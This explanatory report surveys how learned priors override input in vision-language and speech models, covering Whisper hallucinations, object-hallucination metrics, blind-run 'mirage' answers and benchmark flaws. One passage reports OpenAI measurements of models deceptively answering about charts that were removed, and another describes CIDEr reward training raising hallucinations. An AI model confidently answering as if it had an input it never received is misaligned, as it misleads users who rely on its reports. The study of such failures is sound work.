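# When learned priors override input evidence in multimodal and sequence models

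## What does it mean for a prior to override the input?

AI models that describe pictures, transcribe speech, translate or summarise use both their input and patterns learned in training, called priors. When the two point to different answers, the model sometimes gives the one that fits the prior instead of the one that fits the input. This error is called prior override. The wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, so a user has to check it against the input to spot the error.

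In *BaseRSI*, for example, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model (a language model that also receives images), a picture of a five-legged wolf and asked how many legs the animal had. The model answered four in all ten runs. In one run, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility of "a fifth or any trick" but then settled on "a normal walking dog/canine".

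Speech recognisers fail in a similar way. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested the large-v3 version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on 42 clips of room tone without speech. Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a full stop for every clip. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that "thank you" made up about a quarter of the same model's output on sounds without speech, and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Both phrases come from the ends of online videos, and Whisper was trained on transcripts of online audio.

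### How an image or a sound reaches the words

Both systems write their output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The part that does the writing is the decoder. At each step it computes

p(next token | input, text so far)

for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. The computation behind each step, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, write it out, ends with a single vector of numbers for the current position. A matrix turns that vector into one score per token, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

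The input is only one of the two things the formula conditions on. Without it, the formula still yields a full set of probabilities, because a decoder with no input is a language model continuing a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They trained it to predict a special token for segments without speech, but Zolkepli's clips show how often it outputs text anyway.

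A second component, the encoder, first turns pictures and sounds into a list of vectors. In the most common design for images, the encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network, the projector, converts these into the kind of vector that the decoder uses for words, and the system inserts them into the sequence next to the question. The decoder then handles them much as it handles the words of a prompt.

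The alternative is cross-attention, in which the encoder's vectors stay outside the text sequence. Layers of the decoder use these vectors at each step, giving more weight to the ones relevant to the current word. Whisper uses cross-attention. It splits audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. It then encodes the spectrogram, and the decoder uses the result as it generates text.

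The choice between these routes does not seem to matter much for override. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectation. The one model with cross-attention, Llama-3.2-11B, preferred the answer in the picture about 75% of the time. The other ten, which take in images by several routes, ranged from 64% to 82%.

### Prior, evidence and the five-legged dog

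The prior is what the model expects from its training and the surrounding text, before it takes the input into account. Input evidence is the information in the image, sound or source text that should decide the answer. One of Vankadaru and DuTell's pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, so "parrot" is the prior answer and "eagle" is the input answer. To measure how strongly a model expects "parrot", they gave it the same statement without the picture and compared the scores of the two words.

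Whisper's prior includes the surrounding text by design. Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and in training they often supplied the preceding transcript so that the model would learn to use it when the audio was ambiguous. Training can also create unintended priors. Early versions of Whisper produced plausible but nearly always wrong speaker names, because many training transcripts included the speaker's name, which 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals. Further training on transcripts without these names corrected the problem.

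How much evidence does it take to overturn a prior? For two candidate answers, Bayes' rule gives an exact reply, and it is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, use this form. For the number of legs on a dog it reads:

log [p(five | image) / p(four | image)] = log [p(image | five) / p(image | four)] + log [p(five) / p(four)]

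The last term is the prior, and it is added to the evidence term before it, which measures how many times more probable this exact image would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four.

Suppose the prior favours "four" by 99 to 1 and the image, as encoded, favours "five" by 20 to 1. The image evidence is fairly strong, but the prior outweighs it, and the combined odds are 99 to 20 for "four", a probability of 83%. If the image evidence favours "five" by 500 to 1 instead, the combined odds are 500 to 99 for "five", also a probability of 83%. The table gives the same calculations in natural logarithms, where a negative total favours "four".

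| Evidence for "five" | Prior log-odds | Evidence log-odds | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (none) | −4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | 99% "four" |
| 20 to 1 | −4.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 | 83% "four" |
| 99 to 1 | −4.6 | +4.6 | 0 | even |
| 500 to 1 | −4.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 | 83% "five" |

The answer a user reads shows little of how the input changed the model's probabilities. A model that always outputs its most probable answer will reply "four" every time, whether that answer has a probability of 83% or 99%. Even a model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would, at 83%, reply "four" ten times in a row in about one out of six series of ten. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer about a five-legged wolf ten times even if the evidence for the fifth leg considerably affected its probabilities.

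A later section takes up the empirical question of whether real models add up evidence and prior in this way. Even if they don't, the arithmetic gives a standard to compare them with.

### Absent, degraded and contrary input

Prior answers turn up in three situations, and it matters a lot which one a given error comes from.

The input may be absent, as with a blank image or a recording in which nobody speaks. The evidence term for any particular sentence is then close to zero, and the prior alone decides between sentences. But a recording without speech still has a correct transcript, which is an empty one, and half a minute of quiet room tone is fairly good evidence that nobody spoke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that any text produced for such audio is therefore a hallucination, meaning fluent output that the input does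 not support.

Blur, noise and low resolution remove some of the information in the input, which weakens the evidence term but leaves the prior unchanged. In the seven tests where Vankadaru and DuTell applied blur at the image size the model receives, the strongest blur cut the share of picture-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. When they blurred the full-size photograph instead, several models' answers hardly changed, because the software shrinks the photograph before encoding it, which removes most of the blur. Conversely, a photograph that looks sharp to a person may reach the decoder in very coarse form.

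Finally, the input may be clear but contrary to expectation, like an Adidas shoe with four stripes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about ordinary versions of such subjects correctly, but averaged 17.05% on counting questions about altered versions. About three quarters of their answers on the altered images were the ones that fit the ordinary version. Newer models do much better but are still unreliable. On 128 questions from the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured 74.7% accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B and 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

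### Two senses of "override"

In everyday use, "the prior overrode the input" describes a model's behaviour when the input supports one answer and the model gives another. Vankadaru and DuTell use the term this way, which lets anyone check the claim against the picture.

The phrase also implies that the model gave the evidence less weight than it deserved. This normative sense is harder to establish, and a prior can override the input in the behavioural sense without doing so in the normative one. In the earlier example, the prior favoured four legs by 99 to 1 and the evidence favoured five by 20 to 1. The dog has five legs and the model replies "four", so the prior has overridden the input in the behavioural sense. But an ideal reasoner with the same prior and the same blurry evidence would also have replied "four", so the model reasoned correctly from what it had and was unlucky.

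A model could instead receive evidence of 500 to 1 but count only half of it in log-odds. The evidence is worth 6.2 in log-odds, and half of that is 3.1, or about 22 to 1, so the model ends up with 82% on "four". Its output is almost the same as the unlucky model's, but this model has made a mistake in reasoning, and a sharper picture would be an indirect way to fix it.

Barua and colleagues allow for this possibility in their account of conflicts between an image and a passage of text. They gave each source a weight that multiplies its evidence, where a weight of one describes a calibrated observer, who takes the evidence at face value. Fitted weights described the models' choices better than weights fixed at one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) similarly reports that models shift their reliance between image and text in the right direction given how reliable each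 source is, though less well than an ideal observer would.

Relying on the prior is often right, and people do it all the time. Suppose a handwritten note reads "back by noon", but a smudge makes the first letter of "noon" look more like an *m* than an *n*, by 3 to 1. Context favours "noon" over "moon" by perhaps 1,000 to 1, so the combined odds are about 333 to 1 for "noon". A reader who relied only on the ink would get such notes wrong nearly every time. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* models an ideal reader on the same principle. The probability of a word is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the blurred percept given that word. The prior comes either from the word's frequency or from a language model's prediction in context.

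The same applies to a noisy phone line. One model reviewed in *Rational speech comprehension* gives context a larger role when the sound is ambiguous. A listener on a bad line can safely fill in the missing syllable of "I'll call you back in ten min—". But if the missing sound is a digit in an account number, the listener should ask the caller to repeat it, because the context favours no digit over any other.

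It is also unclear which prior a model should have. If one dog picture in a hundred shows an extra leg, prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of four legs are exactly right. A model that always answers "four" will then be correct 99% of the time, but it will score zero on a test set of only altered pictures. We can't tell from either score how the model should treat a real user, who may well be asking about the legs because something looks odd. Benchmarks of altered images are good at detecting override in the behavioural sense, but on their own they cannot show that the model weighed its evidence badly.

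Giving the input more weight does not always help. Li and colleagues showed a model an image of a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked what colour the rind of a watermelon is. The model answered "red", but the user wanted the prior answer, green.

### Failing to perceive, failing to use, and misremembering

A model that says a five-legged animal in a picture has four legs may have failed at either of two stages. Li and colleagues distinguish perception failure, where the evidence is too degraded by the time the model forms an answer, from utilisation failure, where the evidence is present inside the model but the model does not act on it. This report calls the second one use failure.

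Two of Zhang and colleagues' cases illustrate the difference. An image of a five-legged wolf reached the decoder as only 84 tokens, 36 of them covering the legs. When the researchers changed the layer that divides the image into patches so that it produced 2,124 tokens, the model answered "five" in all five runs. A different change, which made the model behave as if the prompt had told it to count what is there and disregard the typical number, did not correct the wolf count on its own. The other case was a car with five rings in its Audi logo. With four times as many tokens on the logo, the model still counted four rings in every run. The counting change alone fixed two runs out of three, and both changes together fixed six out of seven, with the model counting six rings in the remaining run. These are selected cases with few runs each, but they show that the same wrong answer can need different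 repairs.

In a third case from the same work, the model could not resolve the image well but had no expectation to fall back on. It was asked to count the black squares in a grid where each image token covered more than a whole square. There were 58, and its totals were scattered between 52 and 64. The errors in the wolf case did not scatter, because the prior determined the answer where the visual input was too coarse to do so.

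There is good evidence that the odd detail often reaches the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues trained an image generator, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from the last-layer vectors at the image positions of three small models. Human annotators counted the anomalous number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn animals, although the models scored close to zero on those pictures. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the number of legs from the output of vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy.

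A classifier or generator built to extract leg counts can pick up a signal that is too faint to overcome a strong prior when the model answers normally. The wolf example fits this reading, since more tokens fixed the error and an instruction to count did not. In the calculation above, the finer view may have raised the evidence from roughly 20:1 to roughly 500:1. Failures of perception and failures of use therefore have no sharp boundary between them, and being able to extract the leg count is weaker support for a failure of use than it first appears.

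Barański and colleagues draw a similar distinction in speech recognition, between hallucination and mishearing. A recogniser that turns "the sky" into "this guy" has misheard, since its output is wrong but close to the sound. Transcribing the hum of a fan as "Thanks for watching" is a hallucination, because the words have no connection with the sound.

Both failures differ from getting a fact wrong when there is no input to consult. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the model received, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. "Dogs have four legs" is factually correct, but it is unfaithful as an answer about a picture of a five-legged dog. This combination is typical of prior override, where the model applies sound general knowledge when it should have relied on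 the input. In one of the survey's examples, a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article says 2019. If a chatbot gives the same wrong year without being given an article, that is an error of factuality and not prior override, because there was no input to override.

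## Why do image captioners name objects that are not there?

Objects are the easiest part of a caption to check, because a bench is either in the photograph or it isn't. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured how often the captioning systems of their day named absent objects. The systems were small networks trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with object labels and human-written captions. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named at least one absent object.

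### Scoring a caption by hand

Their metric is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has a form for objects and a form for captions:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

One photograph shows a woman on the phone and contains no bench. The captioner Neural Baby Talk generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects it mentions (a person, a cell phone and a bench) is not in the image, so its CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, is 1/3. It also counts as one failure towards CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one invented object. Another captioner, TopDown, generated "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores zero on both.

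The scoring program maps each noun to one of 80 COCO categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It accepts an object as present if either the COCO labels or a human caption includes it. Both sources are necessary because people leave things out of captions, and the label "dining table" doesn't cover the coffee tables that people also call tables.

The fixed list of 80 categories is a serious limit. A captioner can invent a dragon without penalty because dragons are not on the list. There is also no penalty for getting a colour wrong or for describing a five-legged dog as having four legs.

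### Comparing the errors with an image model and a language model

To find out where the invented objects came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models. The first, a classifier, predicted objects from the image alone. The probability it gave to a word in the caption is that word's image consistency. The second, a language model, predicted each word from the preceding words alone. A word's language consistency is one divided by its rank in those predictions, so the top-ranked word scores 1 and the fourth scores 0.25.

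A captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. The classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top guess for the last word was "fork", so the error matches the language model's prediction rather than the classifier's.

The researchers then removed TopDown's components one by one and compared the resulting versions. The full version hallucinated objects in 10.8% of captions, and the worst versions did so in 25.7%. Most of the increase appeared when they removed the feature map, which records what is where in the picture. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors tended to match the language model's rather than the classifier's. One captioner's errors matched the language model's early in training and the classifier's later, which suggests that it learned to write plausible captions before it learned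 to use the picture.

This is good evidence that the prior influences captions, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. A classifier trained on COCO can itself learn that plates usually come with tables, so an error that matches the classifier's output may also come from expectation.

The invented objects suggest that captioners rely on co-occurrence, the tendency of certain objects to appear together in the training data. Nearly every system invented dining tables more than any other object, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Systems also added laptops to captions for pictures of cats and chairs to captions for pictures of dogs. The share of TopDown's captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on a test set whose pairs of objects never appeared together in the training captions.

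### Higher caption scores, more invented objects

The standard metrics of the time, CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, compare a caption with human captions of the same picture. A caption with enough of the right words can score well even if it names an object that isn't there. In one example, a caption with an invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while the correct caption scored 0.54. Across individual captions, the correlation between these metrics and the absence of invented objects was only 0.17 to 0.32.

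Training a captioner to maximise a metric such as CIDEr can make it name more objects that are not there. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five systems with and without extra training that used CIDEr as the reward. The share of captions with an invented object rose in three of them. For TopDown, it rose from 8.4% to 13.6%, while the CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2. A likely reason is that naming a probable object raises the CIDEr score on average, even when the picture gives little support for it.

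Larger models, pre-trained on millions of images with text, had the same problem. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that CIDEr training barely changed the share of captions with an invented object for one such model, VinVL Base, on COCO. On NoCaps, a set of photographs with less familiar objects, it raised that share from 21.2% to 32.1%.

Dai and colleagues also compared pre-training objectives, the tasks a model is trained on before it learns to caption. Without pre-training, their own model named absent objects in 11.6% of COCO captions and 33.5% of NoCaps captions. Two objectives that train the model to match captions to images made almost no difference. Training it to write short descriptions of single parts of an image cut the rates to 9.8% and 13.9%, although its CIDEr score on COCO hardly changed. Matching whole captions to whole images apparently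 doesn't teach the model which word goes with which part of the image.

One training objective hides the object names in a caption and has the model fill them in from the image. Adding it to ordinary caption pre-training reduced the hallucination rate on COCO from 10.9% to 9.0%, while hiding random words had little effect. However, the hidden words came from the same category lists that the CHAIR metric uses to detect hallucinated objects, so the benefit for other objects may be smaller.

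### Longer captions and later errors

Vision-language models write much longer descriptions than the captioners of 2018. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave LLaVA, an early vision-language model, two similar prompts. With "Generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. With "Provide a brief description of the given image", its captions were about 40% longer and 62.7% contained one. InstructBLIP's captions were roughly a tenth as long as LLaVA's, and fewer than 4% contained an invented object with either prompt.

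Longer captions are more likely to contain an invented object partly because they name more objects. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with twelve has a 46% chance. But LLaVA's longer captions also had a higher share of invented objects, 18.8% compared with 10.5% in its shorter ones.

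A developer can improve a CHAIR score by making the model write less. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that methods for reducing hallucination can improve their scores just by changing the length of the captions. CHAIR scores are hard to interpret without the caption length and the share of real objects that the model named.

Invented objects also tend to come late in a caption. In the 2018 captions, which averaged nine words, they appeared on average at the sixth word. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) found that newer models still generally hallucinate more as their responses get longer. One explanation is that small errors build up as the text grows.

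Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested a different explanation, that the model runs out of things it can recognise and carries on with things it expects. They cropped pictures to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe. In another test, they put two sentences about the picture into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier, which supports the explanation. The inventions were not random slips either, since only about 30% of them appeared in just one response when the researchers gave a model five different prompts for each picture.

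High attention to the image is poor evidence that a captioner is using what the image shows. Attention is the weight the decoder gives to each part of its input. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured it in LLaVA-1.5 with 5,000 COCO images. On average, real objects received more image attention than invented ones, but attention to the image falls throughout a caption and invented objects come later. At the same position in the text, invented objects usually received as much image attention as real ones, or more.

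### Asking about one object at a time

Because CHAIR depends so much on the prompt, Li, Du and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. The absent objects come in three kinds, and InstructBLIP's results vary considerably depending on which kind is used.

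| Absent objects | How the researchers chose them | Accuracy on all questions | Wrong "yes" on absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any object not in the picture | 88.7% | 16% |
| Popular | The most frequent objects in the dataset | 81.4% | 31% |
| Adversarial | The most frequent companions of objects in the picture | 74.4% | 45% |

The questions are worded the same way in all three sets, and InstructBLIP's accuracy on objects that were present stayed between 93% and 94%. The sets differ in how strongly the training data, and in the adversarial set the rest of the picture, would lead a model to expect the absent object, so the adversarial set exposes the prior. However, annotators may also overlook objects of this kind, in which case a few of the answers marked wrong are right.

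POPE scores can also mislead, because some models answer yes to nearly every question. LLaVA did so on 95% to 99% of the questions, and its accuracy was only 51% to 54%. Li, Du and colleagues used F1 as the main score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model finds. LLaVA's F1 looked better, at 67.0 to 68.7, but a model that always answers yes gets 66.7. LLaVA's F1 hardly fell from the random set to the adversarial one only because it was already answering yes for almost every absent object.

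The same bias undermines one of the arguments for POPE. Li, Du and colleagues argued that the test is stable because LLaVA's F1 score barely changed across four wordings of the question. But a model that almost always answers yes would get nearly the same score with each wording, however good or bad the test was.

### Object hallucination in models of 2025 and 2026

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, built a harder set of 2,000 questions on 1,000 COCO images. Half concern objects that are present but unexpected. To find them, the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a picture, without the picture, and kept smaller objects in the picture that it predicted would be absent. The other half concern absent objects that fit the scene. The researchers selected these with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They also ran versions in which they chose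 the present or the absent objects at random. The figures below are averages over four wordings of the question, with random variation in the answers switched off.

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on POPE | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy on ORIC-Bench | 79% | 80% | 77% |
| Wrong "yes", random absent objects | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong "yes", expected absent objects | 16% | 16% | 18% |
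| Missed, random present objects | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| Missed, unexpected present objects | 28% | 26% | 31% |

These models answered "yes" to 42% to 48% of the questions on the two benchmarks, so a habit of agreeing does not explain their errors. GPT-5 may be at a disadvantage because its own expectations determined which objects in the images were included in the test.

Zheng and colleagues tested Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model from 2025, on free-form image description using the AMBER benchmark, with a limit of 512 tokens. Of the objects it named, 6.3% were not in the image, and 37.5% of its descriptions contained a hallucination. The older Qwen2-VL mentioned more of the objects that were present (72% against 66%), but 50.3% of its descriptions contained a hallucination.

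Much of the work published in 2026 still uses older models. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIRs of 40.7% for LLaVA-NeXT when it always picks the most probable token, and an accuracy of 80.1% on the adversarial part of POPE. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) describes a common CHAIR set-up that uses 500 random COCO images and the prompt "Describe this image in detail." Scores from different papers are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that the field has no single standard measure and that researchers usually report both CHAIR and POPE.

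### Co-occurrence or poor vision?

The ORIC results suggest that the two causes mostly produce different errors. Whether a model invents an object depends heavily on how expected that object is in the scene. The three models wrongly answered yes for only 2% to 4% of absent objects chosen at random, but for 16% to 18% of absent objects that fit the scene.

Overlooking objects that are present has more to do with vision. The models missed 17% to 19% of present objects even when those objects were chosen at random. On POPE, GPT-5 missed 22% of small objects but only 6% of large ones. Expectation adds to the problem, since GPT-5 missed 16% of large objects on ORIC-Bench.

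Poor image encoding also contributes to invented objects. When Dai and colleagues gave a captioner an image encoder of about the same size that divided images into smaller patches, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 17.9% to 14.7%.

Captioners sometimes name absent objects even when they have enough image evidence to rule them out. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had named was present. In about 10% of cases it answered no, and separate object detectors tended to agree with that answer. In these cases, the model had enough image evidence to answer a direct question correctly but failed to use it when writing the description. Yes/no tests like POPE can therefore underestimate how often a model names absent objects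 when it writes freely.

Many errors probably have both causes. In one ORIC example, GPT-5 reported a sports ball in a picture of a baseball field that contained no ball. A ball in such a photograph may be only a few pixels wide, so failing to see one is weak evidence that it is absent, while the baseball field is a strong reason to expect one.

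## How well do vision-language models score with no image?

Vision-language models answer questions about images they haven't been given, and on many benchmarks they get a large share of these questions right. Researchers measure this with a blind run, in which they ask the model the same question with the image removed or blanked. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did blind runs with leading models of late 2025. They call an answer a mirage if it describes a non-existent image without expressing doubt.

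### Describing images that nobody sent

Phantom-0 tests how often models describe images they were not given. It has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. Each question asks about a picture, but the models received only the text, with no further instructions. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither. On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time.

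With no image, the models often invented very specific details. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate numbered "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, so the two models relied on different priors.

In medicine, the prior is biased towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose a non-existent skin photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" was a common answer, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a question from someone who forgot to attach the picture.

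Small changes in the prompt have a large effect on mirage rates. Most models had rates of 90% to 100% when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding a line that said there was one attachment removed most of this advantage.

The exact rates depend on the judge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two automated judges with human labels and found that both overestimated the mirage rate. GPT-5 may also have overestimated it when judging Phantom-0, although its task was simpler because every confident description there was unwarranted.

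A wrong picture can cause the same problem as a missing one. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models on 19,004 samples, which included unrelated, blank or noisy images. The paper's remedy doesn't change the model. It uses a version of CLIP to check whether the question matches the picture, and withholds the answer if it doesn't. This cut the mirage rate to 7.5%.

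### Training a model to notice that the image is missing

OpenAI tried to fix the problem through training. It gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. For some tasks, OpenAI removed important content from the request, such as the image a question was about. It then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 9% of the model's responses were deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

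GPT-5's high mirage rate on Phantom-0 can be consistent with OpenAI's figure because the two tests differ in several ways. Phantom-0's questions are about everyday and medical pictures, while OpenAI's are about charts and closely resemble a situation the model had trained on. Asadi and colleagues also tested versions of the models with little or no reasoning, whereas OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning model. On Phantom-0, any answer without an expression of doubt counts as a mirage. OpenAI counted responses that a classifier labelled deceptive, and it defines deception as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or actions. A model that both reasons and answers as if it had an image therefore produces a mirage on Phantom-0, but may not be deceptive by OpenAI's definition.

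Later results suggest that the improvement was fragile. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, OpenAI again removed the images from CharXiv but measured how often the model attempted an answer. GPT-5.1 Thinking did so about 34% of the time, whether the prompt's output rules were strict (such as "Only output an integer") or lenient. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8% of the time under strict rules and 54% under lenient ones.

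OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. That accounts for the difference between the two formats, but GPT-5.2 still failed much more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. Its rate of deception in real use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a general measure of honesty can improve while this failure gets worse. The deception test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used conversations representative of real use, so it does not isolate the effect of a missing image.

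### Benchmark accuracy without images

A model that answers questions about missing images can also get them right. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They then calculated a mirage score for each pair of model and benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

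With no image, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across the benchmarks. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

These scores are inflated because the formula does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 70% right with the images and 50% right without them, by guessing at random, has a mirage score of 71%. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks also told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer", so the scores do not measure whether a model would have noticed that the image was missing.

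Random guessing doesn't fully explain the scores models get without images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them. Choosing at random among the five options would give 20%. If we subtract 20 points from both scores, the model kept 57% of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed. Its mirage score, which doesn't correct for guessing, was 71%.

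The text of some questions gives the answer away, through a patient's history that points to the diagnosis or through implausible wrong options. Models may also have seen the questions in training, since the benchmarks are public. When the researchers added the benchmark's name to the prompt, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on both benchmarks they tried, which suggests that it had learned something about these particular question sets.

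ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

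This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions and options contain patterns that reveal the answers. It is much weaker evidence of how the other test-takers reached theirs. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, and a person who had might also have learned which options tend to be right.

### Why did accuracy fall when the model was told to guess?

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess without it. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reasons. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions in 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess, better in five and the same in two.

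The researchers suggest that the model works in two modes. When it is told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. When it responds as if there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark while making up a picture that fits. They describe this explanation as an inference, and the experiment allows simpler ones. The guessing prompt announced the missing image, asked for a guess and asked for reasons. It also still told the model to answer based on the image, which contradicted the new instructions. Any of these changes could lower accuracy without a separate mode of reasoning.

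Whatever the explanation, a model may get a question wrong when told to guess but right when the image is removed without the model being told. Removing only the questions that it guesses correctly therefore leaves some questions in the benchmark that it can answer without the image.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

The same researchers propose a filter called B-Clean. It first runs all the compared models without images and removes every question that at least one of them answered correctly. It then tests the models with images on the remaining questions. On three benchmarks with three models, the filter removed 74% to 77% of the questions. The table gives the accuracies, and those without images are calculated from the published counts.

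| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
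| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

These counts conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model scored more points without images than it gained from having them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

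GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three. After the swaps, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were 1.1 and 2.0 points apart on sets of 428 and 514 questions, which is too close to say that one is better.

B-Clean also removes many questions that need the image. Suppose that every question in a benchmark needed the image, and that three models guessed independently among five options. At least one model would be right by luck on 49% of the questions, and the filter would remove them.

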